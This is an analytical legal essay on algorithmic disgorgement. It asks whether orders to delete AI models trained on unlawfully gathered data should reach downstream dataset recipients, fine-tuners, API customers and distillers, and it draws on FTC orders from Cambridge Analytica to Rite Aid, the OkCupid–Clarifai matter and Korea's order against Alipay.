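# Should remedies for unlawfully gathered training data pass down the model supply chain?

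## Background: how models are passed on, and what courts and regulators can order

Algorithmic disgorgement, which some lawyers call model deletion, is a legal remedy in which a court or regulator orders a company to delete an AI model because the company obtained the model's training data unlawfully. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, first imposed it in 2019, and regulators and claimants in other countries have since taken it up. The order applies to the company that broke the law, but by then other companies may hold something that came from the same data, such as a copy of the dataset or a modified version of the model, or may sell a product that runs on the model. Lawyers disagree about whether the remedy should extend to those companies.

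A model is a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, the legal scholar Christina Lee (2025) estimates that this is about as much text as 14 million copies of the King James Bible.

Once trained, a model can be run by someone who has never seen the training data, and deleting that data does not change the model's weights. But the data leaves traces in the model. Lee points out that if a developer trains a cat detector only on orange tabbies, anyone who tries it on other cats can guess what was in the training set. Some models can also reproduce individual training items almost word for word, which researchers call memorisation.

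### An invented supply chain

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) divides the making of generative AI into eight stages: creative works, data, datasets, initial training, further training, deployment, outputs, and the adjustments developers make in response to those outputs. Different companies can carry out different stages. The sequence of parties is the model supply chain, with the data collector upstream and everyone who builds on the collector's work downstream.

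In a hypothetical example, Firm A runs a free app in which people keep diaries of their medical symptoms. It promises to keep the entries private, then breaks the promise by using them to train a base model, a broadly trained model that others can adapt. The diaries make up 2 percent of the training text, and A has licences for the rest. Four other firms then come into contact with A's data or model.

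| Firm | What it does | What it holds | What happens if A deletes its own data and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the developer | Gathers the diaries and trains the base model | The dataset and the weights | It loses both |
| B, the dataset recipient | Takes a copy of A's dataset | The diaries, and any model B trains on them | Nothing |
| C, the fine-tuner | Downloads A's weights and trains them further on its own insurance letters | A modified copy of the weights, and no diaries | Nothing |
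| D, the API customer | Sends requests to the model on A's servers | Neither data nor weights | Its product stops working |
| E, the distiller | Trains a smaller model on the answers that A's model gives | A student model with weights of its own | Nothing |

A's model is open-weight, meaning that A published the weights, so C could download them. C then fine-tuned the model, which means training an existing model on a smaller dataset for a narrower purpose. D's software sends its requests through an interface called an API. E used distillation, with A's model as the teacher and E's as the student.

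The last column shows a problem for anyone who wants deletion to follow the wrongdoing. D never had any diary entries or model weights, yet it is the only downstream firm that a deletion order against A is certain to hurt. B, which has the diaries, can carry on as before. Lee notes that when a provider takes a hosted model offline, every business that relies on it suffers, including businesses that have never heard of one another. Because a few large providers supply the base models for many unrelated products, a very large number of firms can be in D's position.

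Real chains are more complicated than this one. The same company may fine-tune one model and rent another, and a third party may fine-tune a model that C has already fine-tuned. If C downloaded the weights from a public site, A may not know that C exists.

### What a court or regulator can order

The usual remedies range from those that leave the model alone to those that destroy it. Damages are at the mild end because nobody in the chain gives up anything except money. A pays the diary-keepers for the loss it caused them and keeps both the data and the model. A big award could still easily cost A more than losing a cheap model. Damages are also hard to set in privacy cases, because a diary-keeper may be unable to find out whether her entries were in the training set, let alone what loss that caused her.

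A data deletion order requires A to erase the diaries but lets it keep the model, so A mainly loses the chance to train on the diaries again. Regulators sometimes add a third-party deletion notice, a term that requires A to tell the recipients of its data to delete it, and sometimes to delete their models too. In the example, A would send that notice to B.

An injunction on use goes further, requiring A to stop running the model, or to stop offering it for some purpose or for some years. The weights still exist, so a judge can later narrow or lift the order if A retrains without the diaries or makes a technical repair such as machine unlearning. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. While the injunction lasts, it has the same effect on D as deletion.

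Algorithmic disgorgement is the most severe of these remedies because A has to destroy the weights. American copyright law expressly allows courts to order the destruction of articles that could be used to make infringing copies. The FTC's power is less settled. In 2021 the Supreme Court held, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the agency could not use its main injunction statute to make companies hand over past profits. In a review for the online journal Jotwell, Margot Kaminski reports Daniel Wilf-Townsend's argument that model deletion survives this ruling. In his view, deletion is an ordinary injunction and "disgorgement" is the wrong name for it, because it governs a company's future conduct and takes no money from it.

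Whether a firm has broken the law is a separate question from whether it must give something up because of a remedy against another firm. B may be liable in its own right, since a statute that restricts holding health records applies to B whatever a court does to A. C may have broken no law, yet a regulator may still want its copy of the weights deleted. But under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction binds only the parties, their agents, and people who know of the order and act in concert with them. It would not bind C if C downloaded the weights a year ago and has no dealings with A. To bind C, the regulator would normally have to bring a case against it. The regulator can also make A send C a request, which C is free to ignore unless some other law requires it to comply.

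Product recalls show that the law can sometimes reach people who did nothing wrong. Lee uses them to separate two remedies that share a name, deleting a model because of where its data came from and deleting a model because its use hurts people. The second works like a recall, which depends on a product's danger rather than its history. Car owners with defective Takata airbags are not liable for anything, but the recall still reached most of them, and about 88 percent of the roughly 67 million airbags were off American roads by April 2024. Consumers generally have no duty to return a recalled product, though federal law forbids them to resell it. If A's model were dangerous to use, the same reasoning could cover C's version, provided that C's version had kept the danger. Deleting C's version because of where the data came from would need a different justification.

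### The gains of a wrong

The usual justification is that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* states this principle in almost those words. The Restatement is a systematic summary of American case law on the return of unjustified gains, written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors. Restatements bind no court and have roughly the standing of a very authoritative textbook (Smith 2012, *American Law Institute, Restatement of the Law Third*), but American judges cite them daily.

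Lee illustrates the principle with an embezzler who takes $100,000 from an employer and uses it to buy property that is worth $150,000 by the time anyone notices. The employer may be entitled to the whole property, because letting the embezzler keep the extra $50,000 would make the theft profitable. Disgorgement is measured by the defendant's gain rather than by the claimant's loss, which is the measure for damages.

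It does not help the embezzler that they had $100,000 of their own in the bank and could have bought the same property honestly. The Restatement rejects that comparison. The court asks instead what the embezzler would have had without the investment. Firm A would be making the same kind of argument if it said that it could have paid for comparable diaries, and on this reasoning that argument should also fail.

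In *Sripetch v. SEC*, the Supreme Court held unanimously in June 2026 that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, can obtain disgorgement without proving that investors lost money. The ruling ended a split among the appeal courts (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*). According to a commentary on Mondaq, the Court reasoned that disgorgement takes away the defendant's gain rather than compensating the victim's loss. This suits privacy cases, where the loss is hard to measure.

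Disgorgement is also limited. The American Law Institute's *US Supreme Court Cites Restitution Third* quotes an earlier opinion by Justice Sonia Sotomayor in which disgorgement is measured by the wrongdoer's *net* profits. Under § 51 of the Restatement, the aim is to remove the profit while avoiding a penalty as far as possible.

A court therefore has to trace which gains came from the wrong, and model deletion fits that principle badly. Wilf-Townsend calls the current practice a "no bad bytes" rule, since a little unlawful data is enough to get the whole model deleted. If the embezzler had put $2,000 of stolen money and $98,000 of their own into the property, a proportional share would give the employer $3,000 of the $150,000, and nobody would propose demolishing the building. Wilf-Townsend would have courts ask how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data, and would allow deletion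 of a mostly lawful model only after weighing the developer's culpability, the hardship on each side and the lesser remedies available. Kaminski objects that this brings back the valuation problem that deletion was supposed to avoid. The objection seems right, because A could tell from its records that diaries were 2 percent of the text, but they might be most of the reason the model is any good at medicine.

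The principle weakens further downstream because it concerns a person's *own* wrong, and C and D have committed none. An innocent party can still owe something, however. *Unjust Enrichment*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, describes restitution as a liability based on the defendant's gain, whether or not the defendant is to blame. Smith explains that this is tolerable because an innocent defendant only has to return something that came from the claimant, and does not have to pay with their own money.

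The Restatement has separate rules for the innocent recipient (§ 50), the conscious wrongdoer (§ 51) and the third party who does not count as innocent (§ 52). In his review, *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment by the American Law Institute*, Kremer (2011) explains that a conscious wrongdoer who interferes with someone else's property "will be stripped of gains", while a defendant who does so without fault owes no more than the value obtained in the transaction itself.

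If the embezzler gives the $100,000 to a cousin who suspects nothing, and the cousin buys the property, the cousin owes at most $100,000 on that measure and keeps the rise in value. If the cousin had already given some of the money away in good faith, a defence called change of position could reduce the debt by that amount. Laycock (2012), in *Restoring Restitution to the Canon*, finds that the same Restatement contains a strong presumption against making people pay for benefits they might not have wanted.

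For C, the fine-tuner, the disgorgement principle points to a payment. A court can limit restitution to a sum of money, whereas deletion would take everything, including the work C did on its own insurance letters. So the principle gives a court good reason to act against A but rather little reason to destroy C's model, as long as C is innocent.

That condition may be hard to meet. Under § 69 of the Restatement, which Smith reproduces, a person has notice of a fact if they know it or if other facts would have led a prudent person to inquire. B received millions of medical diaries, so if it never asked whether the diarists had agreed, it will struggle to claim innocence. C saw only weights, so it is less clear whether it had notice, but a letter from A telling it about a deletion order would presumably give it notice from that day on. A third-party deletion notice could therefore change a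 recipient's legal position even if the recipient does not act on it.

### Fruit of the poisonous tree

People who want remedies to reach further down the supply chain often borrow a metaphor from criminal procedure. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, described one early deletion order as making a company "forfeit the fruit of its deception". The phrase alludes to the rule that American prosecutors may not use evidence derived from an unlawful search.

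The rule developed in steps. In *Weeks v. United States* (1914), officers had searched a man's house without a warrant and taken his letters. The Supreme Court held that the trial court should have returned the letters and kept them out of evidence. In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), federal officers had raided a company's office without authority and copied its papers. After a judge made them return the originals, prosecutors used what they had learned from the copies to subpoena the same papers. The Court refused to allow this, because the protection against unlawful searches would mean very little if the government could return the papers and still use what it had learned from them.

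The phrase "fruit of the poisonous tree" dates from *Nardone v. United States* (1939), a case about unlawful wiretaps. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that a defendant who has shown the wiretapping to be unlawful must get the chance to prove that a substantial part of the prosecution's case came from it. The government can then try to convince the judge that its proof had an independent origin.

Three exceptions limit the rule:

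- **Independent source.** Prosecutors may use a fact that they also learned lawfully, by a route unconnected with the search. The Court allowed for this in *Silverthorne* itself.
- **Inevitable discovery.** They may use evidence that they would have found anyway. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984) a murder suspect led police to the victim's body after an unlawful interrogation, and the Court admitted the evidence because a search party was already closing in on the place.
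- **Attenuation.** The link between the wrong and the evidence can become too weak to matter, a possibility Frankfurter had already raised in *Nardone*.

*Wong Sun v. United States* (1963) is an example of attenuation. Federal narcotics agents broke into James Wah Toy's home and arrested him without adequate grounds. Toy's statements led them to a second man, who handed over heroin and gave them information that led to Wong Sun. The Court barred prosecutors from using Toy's statements or the heroin against Toy. Wong Sun had also been arrested unlawfully, but he was released, came back voluntarily several days later and confessed. The Court held that prosecutors could use the confession because its connection with the arrest had faded by then.

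Lee treats the exclusionary rule as the disgorgement principle in another setting. The state did wrong, so it gives up its "profit", the evidence, which becomes useless rather than passing to someone else. The exceptions to the rule limit the loss to what the wrong produced, as tracing does for money.

According to Lee, the party that loses is the one that did wrong, and the case law supports this. In *Wong Sun*, prosecutors could not use the heroin against Toy but could use it against Wong Sun, because seizing it had not violated any of his rights. An older case, *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), is closer to the situation of an innocent company downstream. Private individuals had stolen a man's papers from his office and passed them to the Department of Justice. The Court let the government keep and use the papers because no official had taken part in the theft.

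## The Federal Trade Commission's model deletion orders, 2019 to 2024

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Section 5 does not mention algorithms, so the agency has developed the deletion remedy through the wording of individual orders. Small changes in that wording determine which models a company must destroy and whether anyone tells the other companies that received its data.

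### Cambridge Analytica

The first order, in November 2019, involved a supply chain that already had several links. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, ran a Facebook app that surveyed users and collected their profile data. He trained an algorithm on their answers and the Facebook pages they had "liked" to predict personality from likes alone. Facebook also let the app collect data on users' friends, so he could also score people who had never taken the survey. Kogan's company matched the scores with US voter records and passed them to SCL Elections, a British firm acting for the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which used them to profile voters and target advertising. In *Opinion of the Commission*, the FTC's decision in the case, Commissioner Noah Phillips counts 250,000 to 270,000 app users and 50 to 65 million friends.

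The FTC's case on the Facebook data was based on a lie told to the app's users. About half of them had at first refused to share their profiles, so the app's operators added a promise that it would not download names or any other identifiable information. But it did download users' Facebook IDs, which lead to their profiles.

The FTC's *Final Order* gave Cambridge Analytica ten days to destroy the Facebook data and everything that "originated, in whole or in part" from it, including "any algorithms or equations". It also had to give the FTC a sworn list of everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything derived from it, with addresses and phone numbers. The FTC had good reason to require the list, because Phillips found that other people or companies still held the data or models based on it, even though Kogan and SCL Elections had certified that they had complied with Facebook's December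 2015 demand for deletion.

Even so, the FTC did not require Cambridge Analytica to write to anyone on the list. It brought separate cases against Kogan and Alexander Nix, the consultancy's chief executive, for their part in the deception, and both agreed to destroy the data and the algorithms derived from it. Their settlements were based on their own conduct, so they do not show that a remedy against one party can extend to another.

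No one contested the order against Cambridge Analytica, which had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the complaint, so the Commission took the allegations as true. Phillips cites the FTC's statutory power to make a company stop a deceptive practice, and Supreme Court rulings that let the agency frame an order broadly enough to prevent similar violations. He describes deletion in one sentence and does not argue that the power to stop a practice includes the power to destroy algorithms, so the founding case offers very little justification for the remedy.

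### "Affected Work Product"

In its next settlement, with the photo storage company Everalbum, the FTC called the models to be deleted "Affected Work Product". It used the term in three later settlements, and the definition changed over time.

| Company and year | Alleged wrong | Models the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, photo storage app (2021) | It used facial recognition on photos of people who had not opted in, and kept photos after promising to delete them | Any developed wholly or partly with biometric information from the app's users |
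| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, weight-management programme (2022) | It collected children's data without the required notices and consents, and kept it too long | Any developed with the improperly obtained data |
| Edmodo, online education platform (2023) | It collected children's data without parents' consent, kept it too long, and left schools to deal with consent | Any developed wholly or partly with children's data that it collected without consent from a parent or school |
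| Ring, home security cameras (2023) | It violated customers' privacy in its handling of their videos | Any that Ring could reasonably identify as developed from staff review of certain recordings made before March 2018 |

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum has the widest definition of the models to be deleted. The company had to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from users of its app, whether or not those users had consented. It could, however, keep face embeddings, which are strings of numbers that represent a face, for users who gave consent within 90 days.

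The Everalbum terms were a deliberate change of policy. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton writing in 2022, quote Rohit Chopra's complaint that commissioners had previously let violators keep algorithms that drew much of their value from "ill-gotten data". Chopra called the terms "an important course correction".

The WW and Edmodo cases rested partly on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which generally requires a company to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal data online from a child under 13. WW paid a $1.5 million penalty and had to delete the children's data and the affected models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022). The Edmodo order, filed with the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023),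 ties the definition more closely to the violation than Everalbum's does, because it covers only children's data that Edmodo collected without consent. That could still be a lot of data, since Edmodo held information on about 36 million student accounts in March 2020, one million of them active, as the U.S. Department of Justice noted when the court entered the order.

Ring, which Amazon owns, negotiated the loosest terms. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) covers only models "identified or reasonably identifiable by the Defendant" as products of the reviewed recordings. Ring could also keep an affected model if deletion was "technically infeasible" and its chief executive identified the model and explained the problem under oath.

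Terms like Ring's reward bad record-keeping. Gesser and colleagues advise companies to document what data went into each important model, so that they can prove that a given model never used the unlawful data. But if a company only has to delete the models it can reasonably identify, the same records may force it to delete models it could otherwise have kept.

Within one company, these definitions can reach models far removed from the original data. Gesser and colleagues point out that the outputs of many models serve as inputs to others, so one deletion order may require deleting a chain of models. The orders also bind the company's "successors and assigns", so someone who takes over the business, including its models, will probably inherit the duty to delete. A customer who only bought a copy of the data or the model has no such duty. The deletion terms for Everalbum, Edmodo and Ring do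 not mention outside recipients, although part of the case against Edmodo was that its use of student data had let third parties show students targeted advertising.

### Rite Aid

The FTC first tried to reach other companies' models through a deletion order in its case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in some stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. According to the FTC's December 2023 settlement announcement, two contractors helped Rite Aid build a database of "persons of interest" from tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, taken from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. When the software matched a customer's face with one of these images, it alerted staff, who followed customers around the store, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police.

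Rite Aid's system produced thousands of false matches. It matched some customers to people whom Rite Aid had added to the database over an incident thousands of miles away, and false alerts were more likely in stores in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the technology before using it, and had not asked either vendor whether it had been tested.

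The FTC's main complaint was about how Rite Aid used a facial recognition system, whereas the earlier cases were about how companies had obtained or kept people's data. The FTC also accused Rite Aid of breaking a 2010 order on data security. The settlement banned the company from using facial recognition in its stores for five years.

The deletion term still covered only models derived from the photos and videos. As Lee observes, these might not include the model that had wrongly flagged customers. If a vendor had trained its software entirely on other people's faces, that software could go on running in other shops.

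Judge Kelley Hodge, in the federal court in Philadelphia, entered the settlement on February 26, 2024, according to the FTC. The Commission also wrote the terms into an order of its own, the FTC's *Decision and Order*, which replaced the 2010 order. The deletion provision works as follows:

1. Within 45 days, Rite Aid must destroy the photos and videos and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". It must then confirm under oath that it has done so.
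2. Within 60 days, it must identify every third party, apart from government bodies, that received the images or anything derived from them.
3. It must send each of these recipients the complaint and the order, tell them that the FTC alleges unfair use of the images, and describe the biometric information they should delete.
4. It must instruct them to delete the images and any models derived from them, and demand written confirmation.
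5. It must send the FTC copies of these instructions, and forward any reply within ten days of receiving it.

The instruction in the fourth step covers models that the recipient built itself. If a court imposed the same terms on Firm A, the developer in the invented supply chain, A would have to tell B to delete the diaries and any model B had trained on them. A would also have to write to C, the fine-tuner, if it knew that C had downloaded the weights. D would get no letter because it received neither data nor a model. E received only the model's answers, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether those count as data derived "in part" from the diaries.

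In Rite Aid's case, the most likely recipients were the two vendors that had provided the technology, which may well have received Rite Aid's images while running it. If a vendor had also used those images to improve its product, Rite Aid would have had to ask it, by letter, to delete a model that its other customers relied on. In its announcement, the FTC did not allege that either vendor did this. The police may also have received images, since employees called them about suspected shoplifters, but Rite Aid did not have to send letters to government bodies.

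According to Kaminski's Jotwell review, Lee sees the instruction to third parties as a decided shift in the FTC's use of the remedy. The earlier orders support this view. Cambridge Analytica had to name the recipients of its data but did not have to contact them, and the deletion terms for Everalbum, Edmodo and Ring require neither.

The 2019 approach may have been more useful to a regulator that meant to pursue the recipients, because it gave the FTC their names within ten days. But unless the FTC followed up, a recipient might never learn that anything was wrong with the data. The Rite Aid terms solve that problem and give the FTC much of the same information, though more slowly.

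### How much force a notice has

For most recipients, a letter from Rite Aid has no more legal force than a letter from any other former business partner. A vendor still handling the images on Rite Aid's behalf might count as acting in concert with the company, and the letter would then give it the knowledge of the order needed to bind it. But Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition by 2020, more than three years before the order. It would be hard to argue that a vendor that had kept some images since then for its own purposes was acting in concert with Rite Aid.

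Rite Aid meets its obligation once it has sent the instructions, demanded confirmation and forwarded any responses. The deletion provision does not penalize a recipient that keeps its model or require Rite Aid to follow up. A recipient that wants to comply must also determine for itself which of its models derive from the images, using only a description of the biometric information.

The FTC gains a record of who received the images and who refused to delete them, which could help it bring a case against a recipient. The letter also puts the recipient on notice, but keeping a model after reading the complaint is not automatically unlawful, and the order does not make it unlawful.

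Downstream companies may get better protection from their own contracts. Gesser and colleagues advise buyers of AI products or datasets to check beforehand that the seller had the necessary consents, and to plan how they would operate if a regulator ordered a model destroyed. The FTC usually gives companies 90 days or less to delete a model, which leaves little time to find a replacement.

Rite Aid itself probably lost very little. Outside vendors supplied the software, and nothing in the FTC's account suggests that Rite Aid had trained its own model. Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition* quotes a company statement saying that Rite Aid had stopped using the technology before the FTC's investigation began. Rite Aid was also in bankruptcy when it settled.

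Several of the other orders also applied to companies in financial trouble. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt, and Edmodo avoided paying a $6 million penalty after giving the government sworn statements about its finances. Everalbum is a better test of whether deletion harms a company, because it had developed its own facial recognition technology. Overall, the orders provide limited evidence about how a healthy company would react to the prospect of losing its main model, and whether it would agree to write to its customers about the loss.

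### The dispute over the FTC's authority

The FTC obtained all of these orders without a contest, since Cambridge Analytica defaulted and the others settled. Everalbum, Edmodo, Ring and Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and each gave up the right to challenge its order. Judges signed some of the orders, but only at both sides' request, so their signatures on the Ring and Rite Aid orders are not rulings that the FTC could have forced deletion on a company that refused.

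Gesser and colleagues note that the FTC can often get terms in a settlement that a court might not impose. They expected the agency to keep demanding deletion until a court told it to stop. In September 2025, more than three years later, Kaminski wrote in a Jotwell review that model deletion had "only barely" entered litigation.

If a company challenged a deletion order in court, the FTC would probably rely on fencing-in, the principle that the agency may restrict a violator more broadly than the violation itself to prevent similar conduct. Gesser and colleagues think this leaves the FTC plenty of room for nonmonetary remedies, even after the Supreme Court's *AMG* ruling. Deleting a violator's model fits the principle reasonably well, since it stops the company from continuing to exploit data it should not have. A court might still object to an order covering every model developed "in part"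 with the data, for the proportionality reasons Wilf-Townsend gives.

Fencing-in is much harder to apply to third parties, because it justifies extra limits on a company that has broken the law, and a vendor that received Rite Aid's images may have broken no law at all. This may be why the FTC only required Rite Aid to write to its vendors. The FTC can defend that requirement because it regulates only Rite Aid's conduct, whereas an order to destroy a vendor's model would regulate the vendor.

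Kaminski suggests that the *AMG* ruling also explains why the FTC used deletion so often. The agency lost an important way to take money from violators in 2021 and may have been building a substitute, with Chopra and his fellow commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter as its main advocates. The loss of monetary remedies may account for the run of orders from 2022 onwards, but the FTC had already ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete its algorithms in 2019, and it announced the Everalbum settlement a few months before the Supreme Court ruled.

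### The agency's retreat since 2025

The FTC issued another deletion order in 2024, against the antivirus software maker Avast. Its priorities changed after President Donald Trump took office in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, the government told the agency to review its past orders and seek to modify or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes a dual approach since then, in which the FTC still pursues companies that lie about their AI products but has cut back on cases about what the products can do.

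In December 2025 the new Commission set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing company. The order had barred Rytr from offering a service that writes customer reviews because users might post fake ones. The Commission concluded that the complaint had not described a violation of the law and that the order therefore burdened innovation for no benefit.

In the Rytr decision, the FTC showed that it is willing to undo a settlement, but its reasoning does not easily apply to the deletion orders. Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum broke promises to their users, a kind of deception the agency still pursues. The Rite Aid order is more vulnerable to being undone because it rests on unfair use of a technology. But the FTC's complaint in that case described customers whom staff had actually searched and thrown out, whereas the Rytr order was about what users might do.

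None of the recent settlements that DiResta describes required deletion. The companies had to pay money, leave a line of business or stop making false claims. This is weak evidence that the FTC has retreated from deletion orders, since none of the cases involved a model built on misused personal data. Workado, for example, had advertised its detector of AI-written text as trained on a broad range of writing, when it was trained mainly on academic work. The FTC objected to the advertising, and there was no unlawfully gathered dataset to delete.

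Commissioner Mark Meador was more direct at a conference on March 30, 2026, when he said that data deletion and algorithm deletion "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, took this as a sign that the remedy could fall out of use. One commissioner's comment does not bind the agency, and calling a measure extreme does not rule it out. Still, the FTC obtained these orders mostly by negotiation, and a company has less reason to give up a model, or to notify its customers about it, if it believes the agency would not insist. The case of OkCupid, a dating site whose users' photos ended up with the AI company Clarifai, is a better test of how the FTC now treats a model built on someone else's data.

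## Two models built on another company's data: Clarifai and Alipay

### OkCupid's photos

In September 2014 Matthew Zeiler, the founder of Clarifai, an American company that sells facial recognition, emailed Maxwell Krohn, a founder of the dating site OkCupid, to ask for user photos. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* quotes Zeiler's remark that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data". All of OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. Its president and its chief technology officer helped arrange the transfer, and Clarifai received nearly three million user photos with the users' demographic and location data.

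According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, OkCupid and Clarifai signed no contract, and OkCupid set no limits on how Clarifai could use the data. Clarifai did not pay for the data or provide any service in return. In the hypothetical supply chain, Clarifai would be B, the firm that takes a copy of someone else's dataset.

OkCupid's privacy policy allowed it to share personal information with service providers, business partners and sister companies, or when the law required it. Before sharing with anyone else, it had to tell users and let them opt out. Clarifai was in none of these groups, and OkCupid did not tell its users about the sharing. When the New York Times was preparing a story about the photos in 2019, executives at OkCupid and its owner, Match, drafted a statement to deny helping Clarifai. The FTC opened an investigation after the article appeared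 and had to go to court to make OkCupid hand over information.

The FTC filed a complaint and a settlement on March 30, 2026. It sued Humor Rainbow, which runs OkCupid, and Match Group Americas, which provides services to it. The only charge was that they had deceived OkCupid's users. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of anything or allege that it had trained models on the photos. The complaint mentions Clarifai by name twice and otherwise refers to it as the "Data Recipient".

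Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), the two defendants may not misrepresent how they collect, use, share or delete personal information. The ban lasts 20 years, and they must keep records and report to the agency. They do not have to pay anything, delete anything or write to Clarifai. Clarifai could keep its models even if a court found it bound by the order for acting in concert with OkCupid, because the order forbids only misrepresentations. The law firm Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) calls the case the first Section 5 privacy action since Andrew Ferguson became chair, and notes that many earlier privacy orders imposed compliance programmes or notice duties that this one lacks.

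### What Clarifai deleted

On April 7, eight days after the filing, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data. On April 16 it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress from Massachusetts, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had never shared the data with third parties.

The evidence that Clarifai deleted the photos is stronger than the evidence that it deleted the models. Reuters saw the certificate, and a company that lies to a federal agency risks prosecution. For the models, the public has only an account from Trahan's office of what Clarifai told the office. Clarifai did not answer when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted and how long it had used them. Its statement about "any models" would be true even if it had retired the last of them years earlier.

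Clarifai's assurance about third parties covers the data, but a company that sells facial recognition can license a model to a customer without sharing any photos. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), which otherwise relies on Reuters, points out that nobody outside the company knows whether licensed or derived models survive elsewhere.

Clarifai received the photos more than eleven years before it certified their deletion. By then, any facial-recognition model from 2014 or 2015 would have been obsolete, so destroying it probably cost Clarifai very little. The company would also keep whatever it had already earned from such a model. Reuters reports that Clarifai has had US military contracts and investment from Nvidia, though there is no evidence that the OkCupid photos helped it win either.

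The photos could also have influenced later models, because developers often start a new model from an old one's weights or use an old model to label new training data. If Clarifai did either, it is unclear whether the company counted the newer models as "trained on the data". The broad wording of the Cambridge Analytica order would have covered them.

Deleting the photos was still worthwhile, because Clarifai can no longer leak them or train on them again. But after so long, a payment would match Clarifai's gain better than deletion does. Clarifai would also struggle to show that it was an innocent recipient. It asked a company with a published privacy policy for the photos of millions of people, and received them without a contract. The Restatement's test for notice is whether a prudent person would have inquired, and a prudent person would have asked whether the users had agreed.

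The FTC could not have ordered such a payment in this case. It sued under the injunction statute, which the Supreme Court's *AMG* ruling bars it from using to recover past profits, and Reuters notes that it cannot fine companies for violations of this kind. These limits do not explain why the settlement lacks a deletion term, since the agency had obtained one from Everalbum under the same Section 5. Trahan said the FTC "should have never settled for less in the first place". An FTC spokesman called the issue baseless and accused the Democrats of inventing it.

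### Kakao Pay's customers

Kakao Pay is a Korean payment app that people can link to their Apple account and use in the App Store. Alipay, the payment company of China's Ant Group, processes those payments for Apple. Apple sometimes bills several small purchases together, and it wanted to know how likely a customer was to have too little money in the account. Alipay built a model that gave each customer a non-sufficient funds (NSF) score. The score ranged from 0 to 100, according to a Korean news report translated for the USTR, the US trade representative's office.

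In 2024, Korea's financial supervisor found that Apple had asked Alipay for the scores and that Alipay had then asked Kakao Pay for customer data, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Pay Transferred Customer Information of Over 40 Million to China's Alibaba*.

The Personal Information Protection Commission, Korea's privacy regulator, describes what Kakao Pay sent in its announcement of the case, PIPC (2025). Between April and July 2018, Kakao Pay sent Alipay three batches of data so that it could build the model, covering about 16 million people. The 24 types of data included:

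- phone numbers and email addresses, which Kakao Pay had hashed (converted into fixed codes)
- the date on which each customer joined
- the customer's balance
- the number of top-ups, payments and transfers the customer had made in the past seven days

From June 27, 2019 to May 21, 2024, Kakao Pay then sent data every day, and Alipay used it to calculate scores and update the model. The data eventually covered about 40 million people. Most could never have needed a score, because Kakao Pay included its Android users and, by the commission's figures, Apple iOS users made up less than 20 percent. Kang (2026), in *Court Ruling Not Yet Finalized*, puts the total at 54.2 billion pieces of personal information.

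The commission decided the case on January 22, 2025, and gave each company a different sanction.

| Company | Its role, according to the commission | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Kakao Pay | Sent its users' data abroad without their consent | A penalty of 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million), and orders to correct its transfers and publish the sanction |
| Apple | Had Alipay process the data and calculate the scores on its behalf, without telling users | A penalty of 2.4 billion won (about $1.7 million), a fine of 2.2 million won (about $1,500), and orders to name Alipay in its privacy policy and publish the sanction |
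| Alipay | Worked as Apple's contractor, and built and ran the model | An order to destroy the model, with no fine |

Alipay was a dataset recipient, like B in the invented supply chain. Apple resembled D, the API customer, because it requested scores from a model that Alipay ran. Unlike D, Apple had commissioned the model.

### The order to destroy Alipay's model

The commission did not clearly separate Alipay's own liability from the reach of the remedy. It named Alipay as one of three companies that had broken the rules on sending personal data abroad. But it justified the destruction order on the grounds that Alipay had built the model on data that was unlawfully provided and transferred, and said it wanted to address the root cause of the violations. Kakao Pay was the company that had unlawfully provided the data. Since Alipay paid no penalty, the commission probably saw it mainly as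 the holder of a model that should not exist.

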